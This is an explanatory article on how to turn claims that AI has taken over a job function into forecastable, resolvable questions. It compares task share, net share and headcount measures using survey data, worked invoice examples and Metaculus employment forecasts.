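# How to define and measure the claim that AI has taken over a job function

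## What a claim needs before it can be forecast

People often predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over a job function, meaning a body of work that an organisation needs done, such as customer support or bookkeeping. A few years later, observers look at the same company and disagree about whether it happened. To forecast such a claim and settle it afterwards, they need what forecasters call an operationalization, which is a rule that turns the claim into something observable on a fixed date. Several rules fit the words "AI has taken over", and a company can meet one and fail another in the same month.

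### What one sentence leaves open

In the claim "AI now runs this company's customer support", "this company" could mean the business in one country, the whole group, or the group and the outside call centres it pays. "Customer support" is also imprecise. In its definitions of business functions, the European Commission puts call centres and help-desks in a wider category of marketing, sales and after-sales services, which also includes advertising and telemarketing, so a figure for that category would mix refund requests with sales calls.

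The word "runs" is even harder to define. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a simpler case in *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*: "Will Waymo expand to London?" The robotaxi company could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these would happen months apart. The claim that AI runs a support desk has at least as many readings. AI might draft every reply for a person to send, answer the easy messages on its own and pass on the rest, or answer everything and also decide refunds. Each reading covers different tasks and a different share of the work.

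The sentence also sets no standard of quality, so an AI system that answers every message badly could still satisfy it. The word "now" doesn't specify a period, and a company could hand the whole desk to AI for a week's trial and then bring the staff back. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the claim is true, and the chief executive, the firm that sold the software, the support workers and the customers may disagree.

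Small changes in wording can change the results of even careful official surveys considerably. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms about their use of AI. Until October 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and by the end of that period about 10% of firms said yes. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the rate rose to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms report AI use in marketing, administration and finance. Whether firms are counted equally or in proportion to their employees matters as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, puts the share of firms using AI in at least one function at 18% by the first method and 32% by the second.

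### Functions, occupations and tasks

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up job functions, occupations and tasks. A job function is an area of work within an organisation, such as customer support. An occupation is a category of worker in official statistics, such as "software developers". A task is one unit of work, such as answering a refund request. A support function may span several occupations, including customer service representatives, supervisors, trainers and the engineers who maintain the help pages, while some customer service representatives may work in sales. AI could therefore do most of a function's tasks while an occupation within it keeps growing elsewhere in the economy. An occupation could also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

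Automation means that AI does a task in a person's place, and augmentation means that AI helps a person do it. Firms currently report far more augmentation. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of firms used AI only to augment tasks, and that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. These figures come from managers' own descriptions in a survey that about one in ten businesses answered, so they show the balance only roughly and don't measure the hours involved.

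AI being able to do the work is also different from a company using it to do the work. Economists estimate ability with exposure scores, which express how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. A high score does not measure replacement, because an occupation can stay fully staffed for years after AI becomes able to do its tasks if the software costs too much to install, the law requires a person, or customers object. Checking the claim "AI has taken over support" requires the company's records, because it is about use, whereas "AI could replace the support team" is about ability and requires a test of the AI.

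### The parts of a forecasting question

Public forecasting sites, where people assign probabilities to written questions, have a fairly settled way of writing those questions. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for contest entries on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts with "Will Congress do a good job?" The first revision adds a threshold and a date by asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026. The second adds a source by asking whether the rating will be above 40% in the first update that the New York Times approval tracker publishes after that date. The final version leaves little room for dispute about what is being forecast or how to judge the outcome.

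A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions under which it settles as yes, no or a number. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting sites, tells writers to define every term, decide edge cases in advance and apply a test that comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitely whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, so Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions that each pass, such as one about the country's place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings. Everyday words can also be too vague. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling meat grown from animal cells. Near the end of 2021 the parties could not tell who had won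 because nobody had defined "restaurant" or "regularly sell", and an arbiter had to finish specifying the bet to decide it.

The resolution source is the dataset, document or report that settles the question, and changing it changes the claim. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compares betting sites that list the same events. Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets, both take bets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two readings often differ, so the same bet can win on one site and lose on the other. Question writers also have to decide whether a question is about what the source reports or what is actually true. Metaculus assumes the second unless the author specifies otherwise, and in its checklist it asks for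 fallback sources for such questions.

A claim needs a deadline by which the event must occur, and a resolver who then applies the criteria and announces the result. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators may resolve questions, and they generally reject those that would take more than about fifteen minutes to settle. Kalshi gives the job to a staff member. Polymarket, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains, leaves contested cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, who lose some of their holdings if they vote with the minority.

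With these parts, the sentence about customer support might become this question: Between January 1 and March 31, 2028, will AI systems close at least 80% of the support requests from the company's US customers, with no employee reading or writing any message, and with no more than 10% of those customers writing again about the same problem within a week? The answer comes from the company's published service report, and the question is void if the company publishes none by June 30, 2028. A clairvoyant could answer this question, but it still has an obvious weakness because the company writes the report.

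### Scoring, and what ambiguity costs

Scoring lets people compare forecasters once the answers are in. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the best-known score for this purpose. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the probability that a forecaster gave to each possible outcome, subtracted 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, squared the differences, added them up and averaged the sums over all forecasts. Zero is perfect. The worst result is 2, because the sum runs over both "rain" and "no rain". For yes-or-no questions most people now count only the "yes" side, which halves the range:

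The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability that the event happens and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

Brier designed his score so that forecasters could not expect to improve it by reporting a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Scores with this property are called "proper". Metaculus uses a different proper score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes false certainty more heavily than Brier's score does. In the worked example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to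 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if not.

No score can rescue an ambiguous question, however. Suppose a question asks whether AI will "run" a company's support by 2028. On a loose reading, where AI answers most messages, a forecaster thinks the probability is 0.8. On a strict reading, where no staff remain, she thinks it is 0.2. She cannot tell which reading the resolver will apply and treats them as equally likely. Her forecast is then

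0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Readers can learn almost nothing about AI from that number. Someone who gave the strict and loose outcomes a probability of 0.5 each would publish the same figure, and so would someone certain that the loose outcome will happen and the strict one will not. Changes in the forecast are just as hard to interpret. She would move to 0.6 if better software raised her two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.3, but also if she learned nothing about AI and came to think the resolver was twice as likely to choose the loose reading as the strict one. The vagueness also worsens her expected Brier score. If she had known which reading the resolver would use, her expected score would have been 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in either case. Now it is 0.25, the same as if she always forecast 0.5.

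*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market called Iran-Apr30, in which the price of "yes" fell almost to zero because traders agreed that the rescue operation for an F-15E aircraft did not meet the contract's terms. The market then resolved to "yes", and traders who had bought "no" lost money. A standard statistical test of trading skill would class them as unskilled, although they were responding to public information and had misjudged only how the rules would be applied. Records of who was right about AI and jobs can mislead in the same way.

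### Four tests for a measure

Any measure of "taken over" must be usable as the core of a question like the one above. Four tests help compare candidate measures.

A claim should be observable, meaning that a person outside the company can find the answer without relying on anyone's impression. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied 529,408 Polymarket contracts and found that traders formally challenged the result of 0.31% of them. The rate was 0.08% where an automatic price feed settled the matter and 1.01% where the contract had no identifiable source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. These are correlations, and people may simply write longer rules for murkier subjects. But "AI runs support" is a murky subject, and questions about it have already led to disputes.

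The source used to settle a forecast should be hard to manipulate, because people may try to change it once money or reputation depends on it. Traders on Polymarket bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, using a research institute's maps to settle the outcome. Hours before the deadline, according to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The market paid out on "yes", the advance was removed from the map, and the institute dismissed a staff member. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended an earnings call by reciting words that people had bet he would say. A company that has promised investors an AI-run support desk has a much larger stake than either, and it controls its own definition of a "resolved" request.

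The criteria for settling a claim should track what people mean by "taken over." Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists ways a question can settle cleanly and still miss its point. One is the spurious resolution. A question about loss of life in the South China Sea, meant to capture military conflict, would settle as "yes" if a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. Similarly, a question about whether a support team will disappear, meant to capture AI taking over its work, would settle as "yes" if the company went bankrupt. Thresholds can also go wrong. Asking when 100% of jobs will be automatable makes the answer depend on the oddest job in the economy, and a company that keeps one person on the support desk would fail a 100% test. Criteria should also match the headline, because most readers remember only the headline.

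A claim needs a source that is likely to still exist at the deadline. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert settle 100 machine-written questions by hand. The expert annulled three because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped one data collection, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures for the other two. Those questions ran for less than three months. A claim about a job function may run for five years, which gives its source more time to disappear. A source can also survive but change what it measures. A forecast in mid-2025 that the Census Bureau's AI-use rate would pass 15% by the following spring would have come true, but mostly because the survey's wording changed.

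There are five competing ways to measure whether AI "runs" a job function, each based on a different meaning of "runs". Task share is the proportion of the function's work that AI does, weighted by number of items, hours or value. Headcount is the number of people who still work in the function or occupation. Decision authority is the power to commit the organisation to an action, such as a refund, without a person's prior approval. Spend under autonomous control is the money that AI commits, or decides whether to pay, without that approval. The last measure is the verdict of judges who examine the AI's work and decide whether the AI could replace the staff.

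## Counting the share of the work that AI does

Most people mean task share when they say that AI has taken over a function. A manager who reports that AI handles 60% of the support queue, for example, is reporting a task share. The best argument for task share is that it measures the work directly. Whether AI has taken over a company's bookkeeping depends on who or what does the bookkeeping, and the size of the payroll is only a rough guide to that because it also depends on sales, interest rates and whether the company has just bought a rival.

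Task share also changes before employment does. A company whose AI starts processing half its invoices may keep every clerk for a year or two, because business is growing or because managers would rather wait for people to leave than pay them off. In the second quarter of 2026, 39% of employed US adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Yet Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their organisations.

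Finally, task share is a percentage, so forecasters can track it from year to year instead of waiting to learn whether AI has taken over the whole function. That is useful because AI usually does only part of a task. Martin Fleming, an economist at MIT whom Krass quotes, thinks full automation makes sense for relatively few tasks and calls partial automation "pervasive".

### The formula and its weights

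To calculate a task share, an analyst lists the tasks in the function, gives each one a weight and estimates how much of each AI does:

Task share = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task i, the weights add up to 1, and aᵢ is the fraction of task i that AI does, from 0 to 1. The weights can be each task's share of the items, hours or money involved, and this choice can determine the answer.

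An accounts department might receive 1,000 invoices a month. Of these, 800 are routine and take a clerk 3 minutes each, or 40 hours in all. The other 200 are exceptions, with a missing order number or a disputed price, and take 24 minutes each, or 80 hours in all. If AI does all the routine invoices and none of the exceptions, its share of the work is 80% by number of invoices (800 of 1,000) but 33% by hours (40 of 120). If routine invoices average $200 and exceptions $4,000, its share by value is 17% ($160,000 of $960,000).

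All three figures describe the same office in the same month. The firm that sold the software will quote the 80%, and if the question doesn't specify the weights, the resolver can accept that figure.

Hours are usually the best weights for a claim about taking over a function, because hours are what the organisation would otherwise pay people for. But they are harder to get. Once AI does every routine invoice, the figure of 3 minutes for doing one by hand has to come from records made before the change. Someone also has to judge what fraction of each task AI does. Suppose AI also collects the documents for each exception, and a manager reckons this is a quarter of the work on exceptions. The hours-weighted share then rises from 33% to 50%. If another manager put the fraction at an eighth, the share would be about 42%.

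### Checking and repair

The calculation so far leaves out the time clerks may spend checking the invoices that AI has processed. If checking takes one minute per routine invoice, the clerks spend 800 minutes on it, and their total working time falls from 7,200 minutes to 5,600, a saving of 22% instead of 33%. If checking takes three minutes, they save nothing, although AI still processes 80% of the invoices. Correcting mistakes reduces the saving further. If checks take one minute but 40 of the 800 invoices turn out wrong and each takes 24 minutes to correct, the clerks work 6,560 minutes, a saving of 9%.

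A net version of the measure allows for this:

Net share = (H₀ − H₁) / H₀

H₀ is the time people would need to produce the output without AI, and H₁ is the time they spend with it, including checking and repair. Unlike the simple task share, the net share can be negative, which happens when the work takes people longer with AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, cites a 2025 randomized trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools. The review also notes that most such studies used tools well behind the best available, so the trial is a poor guide to developers' speed now. The trial does show that heavy use of AI doesn't always save human time.

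### Work that exists only because AI is cheap

Both versions divide by the total amount of work, which AI can change. Suppose the accounts department also has AI write 4,000 payment reminders a month, which nobody would have paid a clerk to write. AI now does 4,800 of 5,000 items, or 96%. If the department counts each reminder as the 3 minutes a clerk would have needed, AI's share by hours also rises, from 33% to 75%. The clerks still handle the same 200 exceptions. Counting lines of code, as in the disputed prediction that AI would write 90% of code, has the same weakness.

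The denominator can also grow when people take on more work, which lowers AI's share. Hamilton's *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time* describes a University of California, Berkeley study that followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months. Their work became more demanding, and they took on a wider range of tasks. If staff fill the hours that AI frees with new projects, AI's share of all hours may barely move, even though it does most of what the staff used to do.

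One remedy is to fix the baseline. Some question writers define the automated fraction of labour using all the hours people worked in 2023 and the outputs those hours were meant to produce. At the later date, the resolver estimates how many fewer human hours the same outputs, or close substitutes, would need. In the accounts department, the baseline is 120 hours for 1,000 invoices. The reminders don't count because nobody produced them in the baseline year, so the automated share returns to 22%, or 9% after repairs.

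Proponents of the definition admit that settling a question with it may take a small research project. Somebody has to decide what counts as a close substitute. For example, the definition counts waiters' work as automated when McDonald's replaces them with ordering screens, even though the screens don't provide a waiter's attention. The result also depends on the base year. Measured from a time when most people farmed, more than 99% of labour is already automated.

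The baseline also doesn't separate AI from other causes. Secretaries' hours fell after 1960 largely because managers began typing their own messages, and a claim about AI needs a rule for excluding changes like that. The method is still workable for a single function over five years if someone records the tasks, volumes and times at the start. It gets harder as the outputs change, since a support desk in 2031 will answer questions about products that weren't on sale in 2026.

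### The expert panel's question on work hours

The best-known forecasting question of this kind covers the whole US economy. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Panellists forecast the percentage of US work hours that a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study will estimate as "assisted by generative AI" at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

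Under the resolution criteria, if no new edition appears, the institute picks a comparable national survey. If the study reports a range, the average of the range is used. If no acceptable study exists, the panellists estimate the current figure, and this "nowcast" becomes the answer. This allows the question to be resolved, but it means that panellists help decide whether their own forecasts were right. The institute intends to score the nowcasts in a way that rewards honesty.

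The median expert forecast that AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The median member of the public forecast 10% for 2030. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter of them forecasting 9% or less and another quarter 30% or more. A small play-money market on Manifold, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, uses the same question, and its traders are no more certain. They give about a 44% chance that the share will be below 20%, and a 20% chance to a leftover category that can only mean more than half of all hours.

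The St. Louis Fed study draws on the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of working-age adults. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run the survey every quarter since 2024 and now publish a public tracker (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2025, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*). The study's figure is less precise than its decimal places suggest, because it is estimated from ranges. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by the same economists, explains that respondents report whether they used AI on one workday, more than one or every workday. They then choose a bracket for how long they actively used it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. The economists calculate the lowest and highest totals that fit the answers and publish the midpoint.

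Someone who works 40 hours over five days and reports using AI on "more than one" day, for "1 to 4 hours" a day, could have used it for between 2 and 16 hours. The midpoint is 9 hours, or 22.5% of the working week.

Revisions to the survey's estimates have made the panel's forecasts hard to interpret. The organisers gave panellists a starting figure of 2.0% for September 2024, taken from an early version of the study. They described it as the average of the study's range, but the range printed beside it, 1.3% to 5.4%, has a midpoint of 3.35%. A later version put the range for November 2024 at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Compared with 4.1%, the median forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 implies no growth instead of a doubling, and the 18% forecast for 2030 is a little over four times the starting point instead of nine times. Nobody can tell how many panellists were forecasting a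 level and how many were forecasting growth from the figure they were given.

The newest measurement, for the second quarter of 2026, is 6.3%, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If the figure keeps rising by the same number of points each quarter, it will reach about 8.5% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 10% and 23% by those dates. The panel's 18% lies between the two 2030 figures, so the data don't yet suggest that it is too high or too low.

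Figures for single occupations are too noisy to support firm conclusions. Among computer and mathematical workers, the assisted share rose from 9.2% in late 2024 to 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026, but it fell from 11.9% to 9.7% over two quarters in between. For life, physical and social scientists, Bick and colleagues report 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% two quarters later and 10.1% the next quarter. Work habits are unlikely to have changed that fast, so the swings probably reflect the small number of respondents in each group.

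### Why "assisted" is not "done by"

The panel's 18% refers to assisted hours, meaning hours in which a person was using AI, so it is not a forecast that AI will do 18% of American work. If a lawyer spends an hour with a chatbot, the full hour counts whether the chatbot drafted the whole contract or suggested one synonym. In terms of the formula, the survey records the time people spent on tasks where a is above zero, but not the size of a.

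Better AI could even push the figure down. One of the panellists asked how to count a five-hour brief that AI lets him finish in 30 minutes. Under the survey's method, it counts as half an hour of AI-assisted work. In a week that used to have 40 hours of work and now has 35.5, that is 1.4% of hours, although AI has removed more than 11% of the original week. The same panellist described the extreme case, in which AI takes over the accountants' reports completely and no accountants remain. Their hours disappear from both the numerator and the denominator, so a function that AI had fully taken over would add nothing to the measure.

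The time-savings series from the same survey comes closer to measuring the net share. AI users estimate how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the saving at 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, and the FRED Blog gives 2.2% for the second. Dividing the second-quarter saving by the 6.3% of hours assisted gives about 21 minutes saved for each hour of use. The series still has no fixed baseline, because people estimate how long this week's tasks would have taken without AI, including tasks they would never have taken on without it. It also leaves out anyone whose job no longer exists.

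Question writers can set a stricter test by asking about delegation instead. When a Metaculus question closed in November 2024, its 20 forecasters estimated that 84% of remote workers in the US would, in 2030, hand AI independent tasks of more than an hour at least three times a week. This figure isn't directly comparable with the panel's 18% because the two questions count different things. A remote worker who hands over three tasks a week of just over an hour each qualifies, though those tasks could be only about 7.5% of a 40-hour week.

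### Who holds the data

Outsiders need data to calculate the share of an organisation's tasks that AI does, and the organisation, its AI suppliers and its workers each hold some of that data.

The organisation has the most useful records. Its invoicing or support software logs every item, often with the time each person spent on it, and some employers also install software that tracks what staff do at their computers. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring AI use from such records, cites a report by the monitoring firm ActivTrak that covers 443 million work hours at 1,111 organisations. An employer that wants a high number can get one from its own logs by weighting by items, counting an invoice as AI's work if AI touched it at any stage, moving difficult cases to an outside contractor, or leaving out checking time. Time records can also mislead when nobody intends it. Metaculus'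 *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* mentions "dark leisure", where staff who finish sooner with AI gain nothing by handing the time back, so they stay at their desks and do something else, and their recorded hours don't fall.

AI providers can see what users ask for across thousands of companies. The review of forecasting research suggests that the leading AI companies publish usage data in the reports that accompany new models. But a provider sees only the work that reaches its own systems. It has no record of the invoices that clerks processed by hand, for example, so it can't calculate the share that AI handled. It also usually can't tell whether anyone used the AI's answer. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares chat logs with its own survey and finds that log-based measures put too many conversations into generic activities common to many occupations.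 Exposure scores that economists build from usage data have the same problem. A provider also chooses which conversations to sample and how to classify them, and it sells the product whose spread it is measuring.

Worker surveys include people who don't use AI, so they have a denominator, and no single company can do much to move a national result. Like the Census Bureau's survey of firms, though, they depend heavily on wording. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that in early 2026 Gallup found half of US employees used AI at work at least occasionally over a year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly. A Federal Reserve staff note, summarized by TechInformed, compares the Bureau's 18% of firms with two other surveys, which put adoption at 41% of workers, and at 78% of the labour force if everyone at an adopting firm counts. The note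 attributes the differences to the units, the framing of the questions, what respondents know and perhaps a wish to give the approved answer. That wish could lead workers to exaggerate their AI use if their boss demands it, or to keep quiet about time saved if they fear redundancy.

Surveys show that people have so far spread AI thinly across their work. In a summary for the St. Louis Fed, Bick and his co-authors report that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. These figures are shares of people using AI, so they can't show how much of a task AI did. Surveys are weakest where AI has taken over the most, because no worker can report a task that AI did without one. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers 11 job tasks, and fewer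 workers reported using AI for customer support than for searching for information or writing. That may be accurate, but the survey would miss customers whom AI answered with no employee involved.

Only a company's own logs have enough detail to test a claim about one of its functions, and the question has to limit what the company can do with them. The writer can fix the list of tasks and the minutes each one takes before the AI arrives, and require an outside auditor to draw a random sample of finished items at the deadline. The auditor would then add up the staff time behind each sampled item, including checking, corrections and contractors' work.

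## Counting the people still employed

Measuring headcount requires much less cooperation from companies than measuring task share does. Governments regularly publish employment figures that don't come from AI companies. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses its own surveys to count customer service representatives, so a firm that sells support software has no say in the figure.

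Jobs are also what most people have in mind when they worry about AI. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* cites an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared permanent job loss from AI. Headcount also has a natural end point, because once nobody works in a function, the choice of weights or baselines no longer matters.

Most claims concern the long period before that point, when headcount is harder to interpret. Headcount can fall for reasons other than AI, and it can rise while AI takes over most of the work.

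### What official statistics count

The main source for the United States is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every year for about 830 occupations. The Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, gives quicker figures for broader categories. Both count workers by occupation across the whole country, so neither can be used to check a claim about one company's support desk. That would require the company's own payroll, which can also shrink if the company moves the work to an outside call centre.

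Even a count of a whole occupation depends heavily on where the category ends. One trader in the Manifold market *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%* thought the official figure of about 140,000 programmers had to be far too low, then found that the BLS counts "software developers" separately and that there are many more of them. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, puts programmers at 0.29% of US employment in 2022 and developers at 1.37%. If employers retitled half of their programmers as developers, the market would settle as "yes" without anyone losing a job.

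Crane and Soto had the same difficulty drawing a boundary when they defined "coders". They used a Labor Department database that rates how important programming is to different occupations. It has no rating for software developers, and an estimate based on developers' listed tasks came out low because most of those tasks involve designing software and meeting clients. Crane and Soto counted developers as coders anyway.

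The categories themselves change from time to time. The OEWS follows the Standard Occupational Classification, which was last revised in 2018. Chmura's *2018 Hybrid SOC Codes in JobsEQ* lists 57 occupations that only received a new code in the move from the 2010 edition, such as programmers of computer-controlled machine tools. A crosswalk, a table that matches old codes to new ones, converts these exactly. But when a revision splits an occupation or merges two, someone has to estimate how many workers belong in each occupation.

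Forecasting questions differ in how they handle revisions to the occupational classification. The Manifold market is void if a future edition has no direct equivalent for computer programmers. This avoids a doubtful answer, but a government might well drop the category because few programmers were left, which would void the market. Metaculus settles its occupation questions by the 2025 classification and converts later data back to it, so its questions survive a revision but the conversion adds some estimation error.

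Official figures also arrive late. In March 2024, Metaculus opened the question *How many people will work in these AI-automatable jobs in the US*, about employment in May 2025, and scheduled the answer for May 2026. The monthly data come sooner but have gaps and get revised. The Current Population Survey has no data for October 2025, so Crane and Soto interpolated between September and November. In its report for November 2026, the BLS cut its estimates of September and October job growth by a combined 78,000. Therefore, if a small change could decide a question's answer, the question should name the release that settles it.

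### The Metaculus forecasts

The largest attempt to forecast AI's effect on headcount is the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which Metaculus launched in April 2026. It draws on a tournament of 93 questions about employment, wages, hours, graduates and the wider economy. Anyone can enter a forecast, and five professional forecasters with strong records must also explain theirs. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

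Forecasters predict the percentage change from 2025 in the OEWS employment figure for each occupation. The table gives Metaculus' median forecasts on December 5, 2026, for total employment and for the occupations with the three lowest and three highest forecasts for 2035. The last column shows the range that has a 50% chance under the combined forecast.

| | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
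| All US employment | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% |
| Physicians | +2.1% | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% |
| Engineers | +3.7% | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |

The median forecast is that total employment will not change by 2027. The BLS projects growth of 3.1% between 2024 and 2034, and the forecasters' figure for the mid-2030s is about five percentage points lower.

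The ranges matter more than the medians because they show that forecasters aren't sure whether employment will rise or fall. Nurses are the only occupation in the table for which the middle half of the forecast lies entirely on one side of zero. For software developers, the combined forecast gives a one-in-four chance that employment falls by nearly a third or more and a one-in-four chance that it grows by about 5% or more.

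Metaculus also charts the "most vulnerable" and "least vulnerable" occupations, based only on its forecasts. It averages the three lowest occupation medians for 2035 and the three highest, which currently gives about −9.6% and +6.9%. The occupations in each group can change as opinions do. By the same rule, Metaculus' medians of June 5, 2026 would have put lawyers in the bottom group and restaurant servers in the top one. Servers' median for 2035 was then +8.2% and is now −1.8%. Nothing in six months could have settled much about restaurants in 2035, but the number of forecasters grew from 31 to 52, and a median of a few dozen forecasts moves easily.

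The Hub covers fifteen occupations, which do not include customer service representatives or bookkeepers. Anyone who wants a forecast for either job would have to write a question for it.

### Testing whether AI is the cause

None of the occupation questions mentions AI. If the number of software developers falls 10% by 2035, forecasters who predicted the drop will score well whether AI, a recession or a tax change caused it. This makes the questions easy to settle, but it is unclear how much of the forecast concerns AI.

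Metaculus accepts that AI can't explain everything in the forecasts, but gives reasons for thinking it explains most of it. One is the gap between the forecasts and the BLS projection, which Metaculus treats as a baseline with little or no AI. Another is the written reasoning of its professional forecasters, most of whom discuss AI. Metaculus has also added conditional questions, in which forecasters make the same employment forecast assuming that something else happens. If real GDP grows, the median forecast is a 1.2% fall in total employment by 2035. If AI stalls at roughly its 2026 abilities, as measured by benchmarks, the median is a 0.7% rise.

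Compared with the unconditional −2.2%, the second figure suggests that forecasters blame further AI progress for about three points of lost employment. The real gap in their minds is probably wider, because the unconditional forecast already includes some chance that AI stalls. Suppose they put that chance at 20%. Treating the medians as averages, the forecast for a world where AI keeps improving would be

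(−2.2 − 0.2 × 0.7) / 0.8 ≈ −2.9,

and the gap between the two worlds would be about 3.6 points.

The comparison in the conditional questions leaves out whatever today's models do to employment once companies have fully adopted them, because a world in which AI stalls still has the AI of 2026, which can spread. On its page for the question, Metaculus lists forecasters' reminders that the cost of that AI can keep falling and that users will learn to get more out of it.

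If AI stopped improving, share prices could also crash and cause job losses, because investors have bet heavily on it. Some forecasters on Metaculus' companion question, *US employment change vs 2025 given stagnant AI funding?*, expect something like the end of the dot-com bubble. A forecast for that world combines in one number the jobs that AI would have taken and the jobs that the crash would destroy, so the two effects can't be separated.

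The GDP question is even less useful. It excludes recessions, which seem to account for about one point of the expected fall, but it doesn't exclude the effect of an ageing population. It also keeps every scenario in which AI raises output while cutting employment, which is the case people most want to isolate.

Different numbers of people answered each question (61 for the plain forecast, 48 for stalled AI and 41 for GDP growth), so part of any gap between the forecasts may come from who took part. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same professional forecasters. The gap is also unstable. Six months earlier, the stalled-AI median for 2035 was −0.2%, which implied that further AI progress would reduce employment by under two percentage points instead of three. The conditional questions cover only total employment, so they don't show why forecasters expect fewer developers or financial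 specialists.

The stalled-AI forecast weakens the argument from the BLS baseline. Even with AI frozen at its 2026 level, forecasters expect employment to grow by only 0.7%, more than two percentage points less than the government projects over a period one year earlier. Nearly half of the gap between Metaculus and the BLS is therefore unrelated to future AI progress. It could come from existing AI, from falling birth rates, which forecasters also mention, or from disagreement about immigration.

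### How employment can rise during a takeover

Suppose the attribution problem went away and everyone agreed on what AI had done. Headcount could still give the wrong answer, for a reason that is a matter of arithmetic:

Employment = output × labour per unit of output

Suppose a firm has 100 bookkeepers processing invoices, and AI takes over 60% of the work, so each invoice needs 40% as much of a person's time. If the number of invoices stays the same, the firm needs 40 bookkeepers. If cheaper processing brings in new clients and the volume triples, it needs 3 × 0.4 × 100 = 120. Employment has then risen 20%, and a forecaster who said that AI would take over bookkeeping would lose a bet settled by headcount, even though AI does most of the work on every invoice.

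When AI does a fraction a of the work, output has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a) to keep employment level. At 20% that factor is 1.25, which a growing business might reach in a few years. At 60% it is 2.5, and at 90% it is 10. Headcount is therefore most misleading in the early and middle stages of automation, and becomes more reliable as AI's share approaches 100%.

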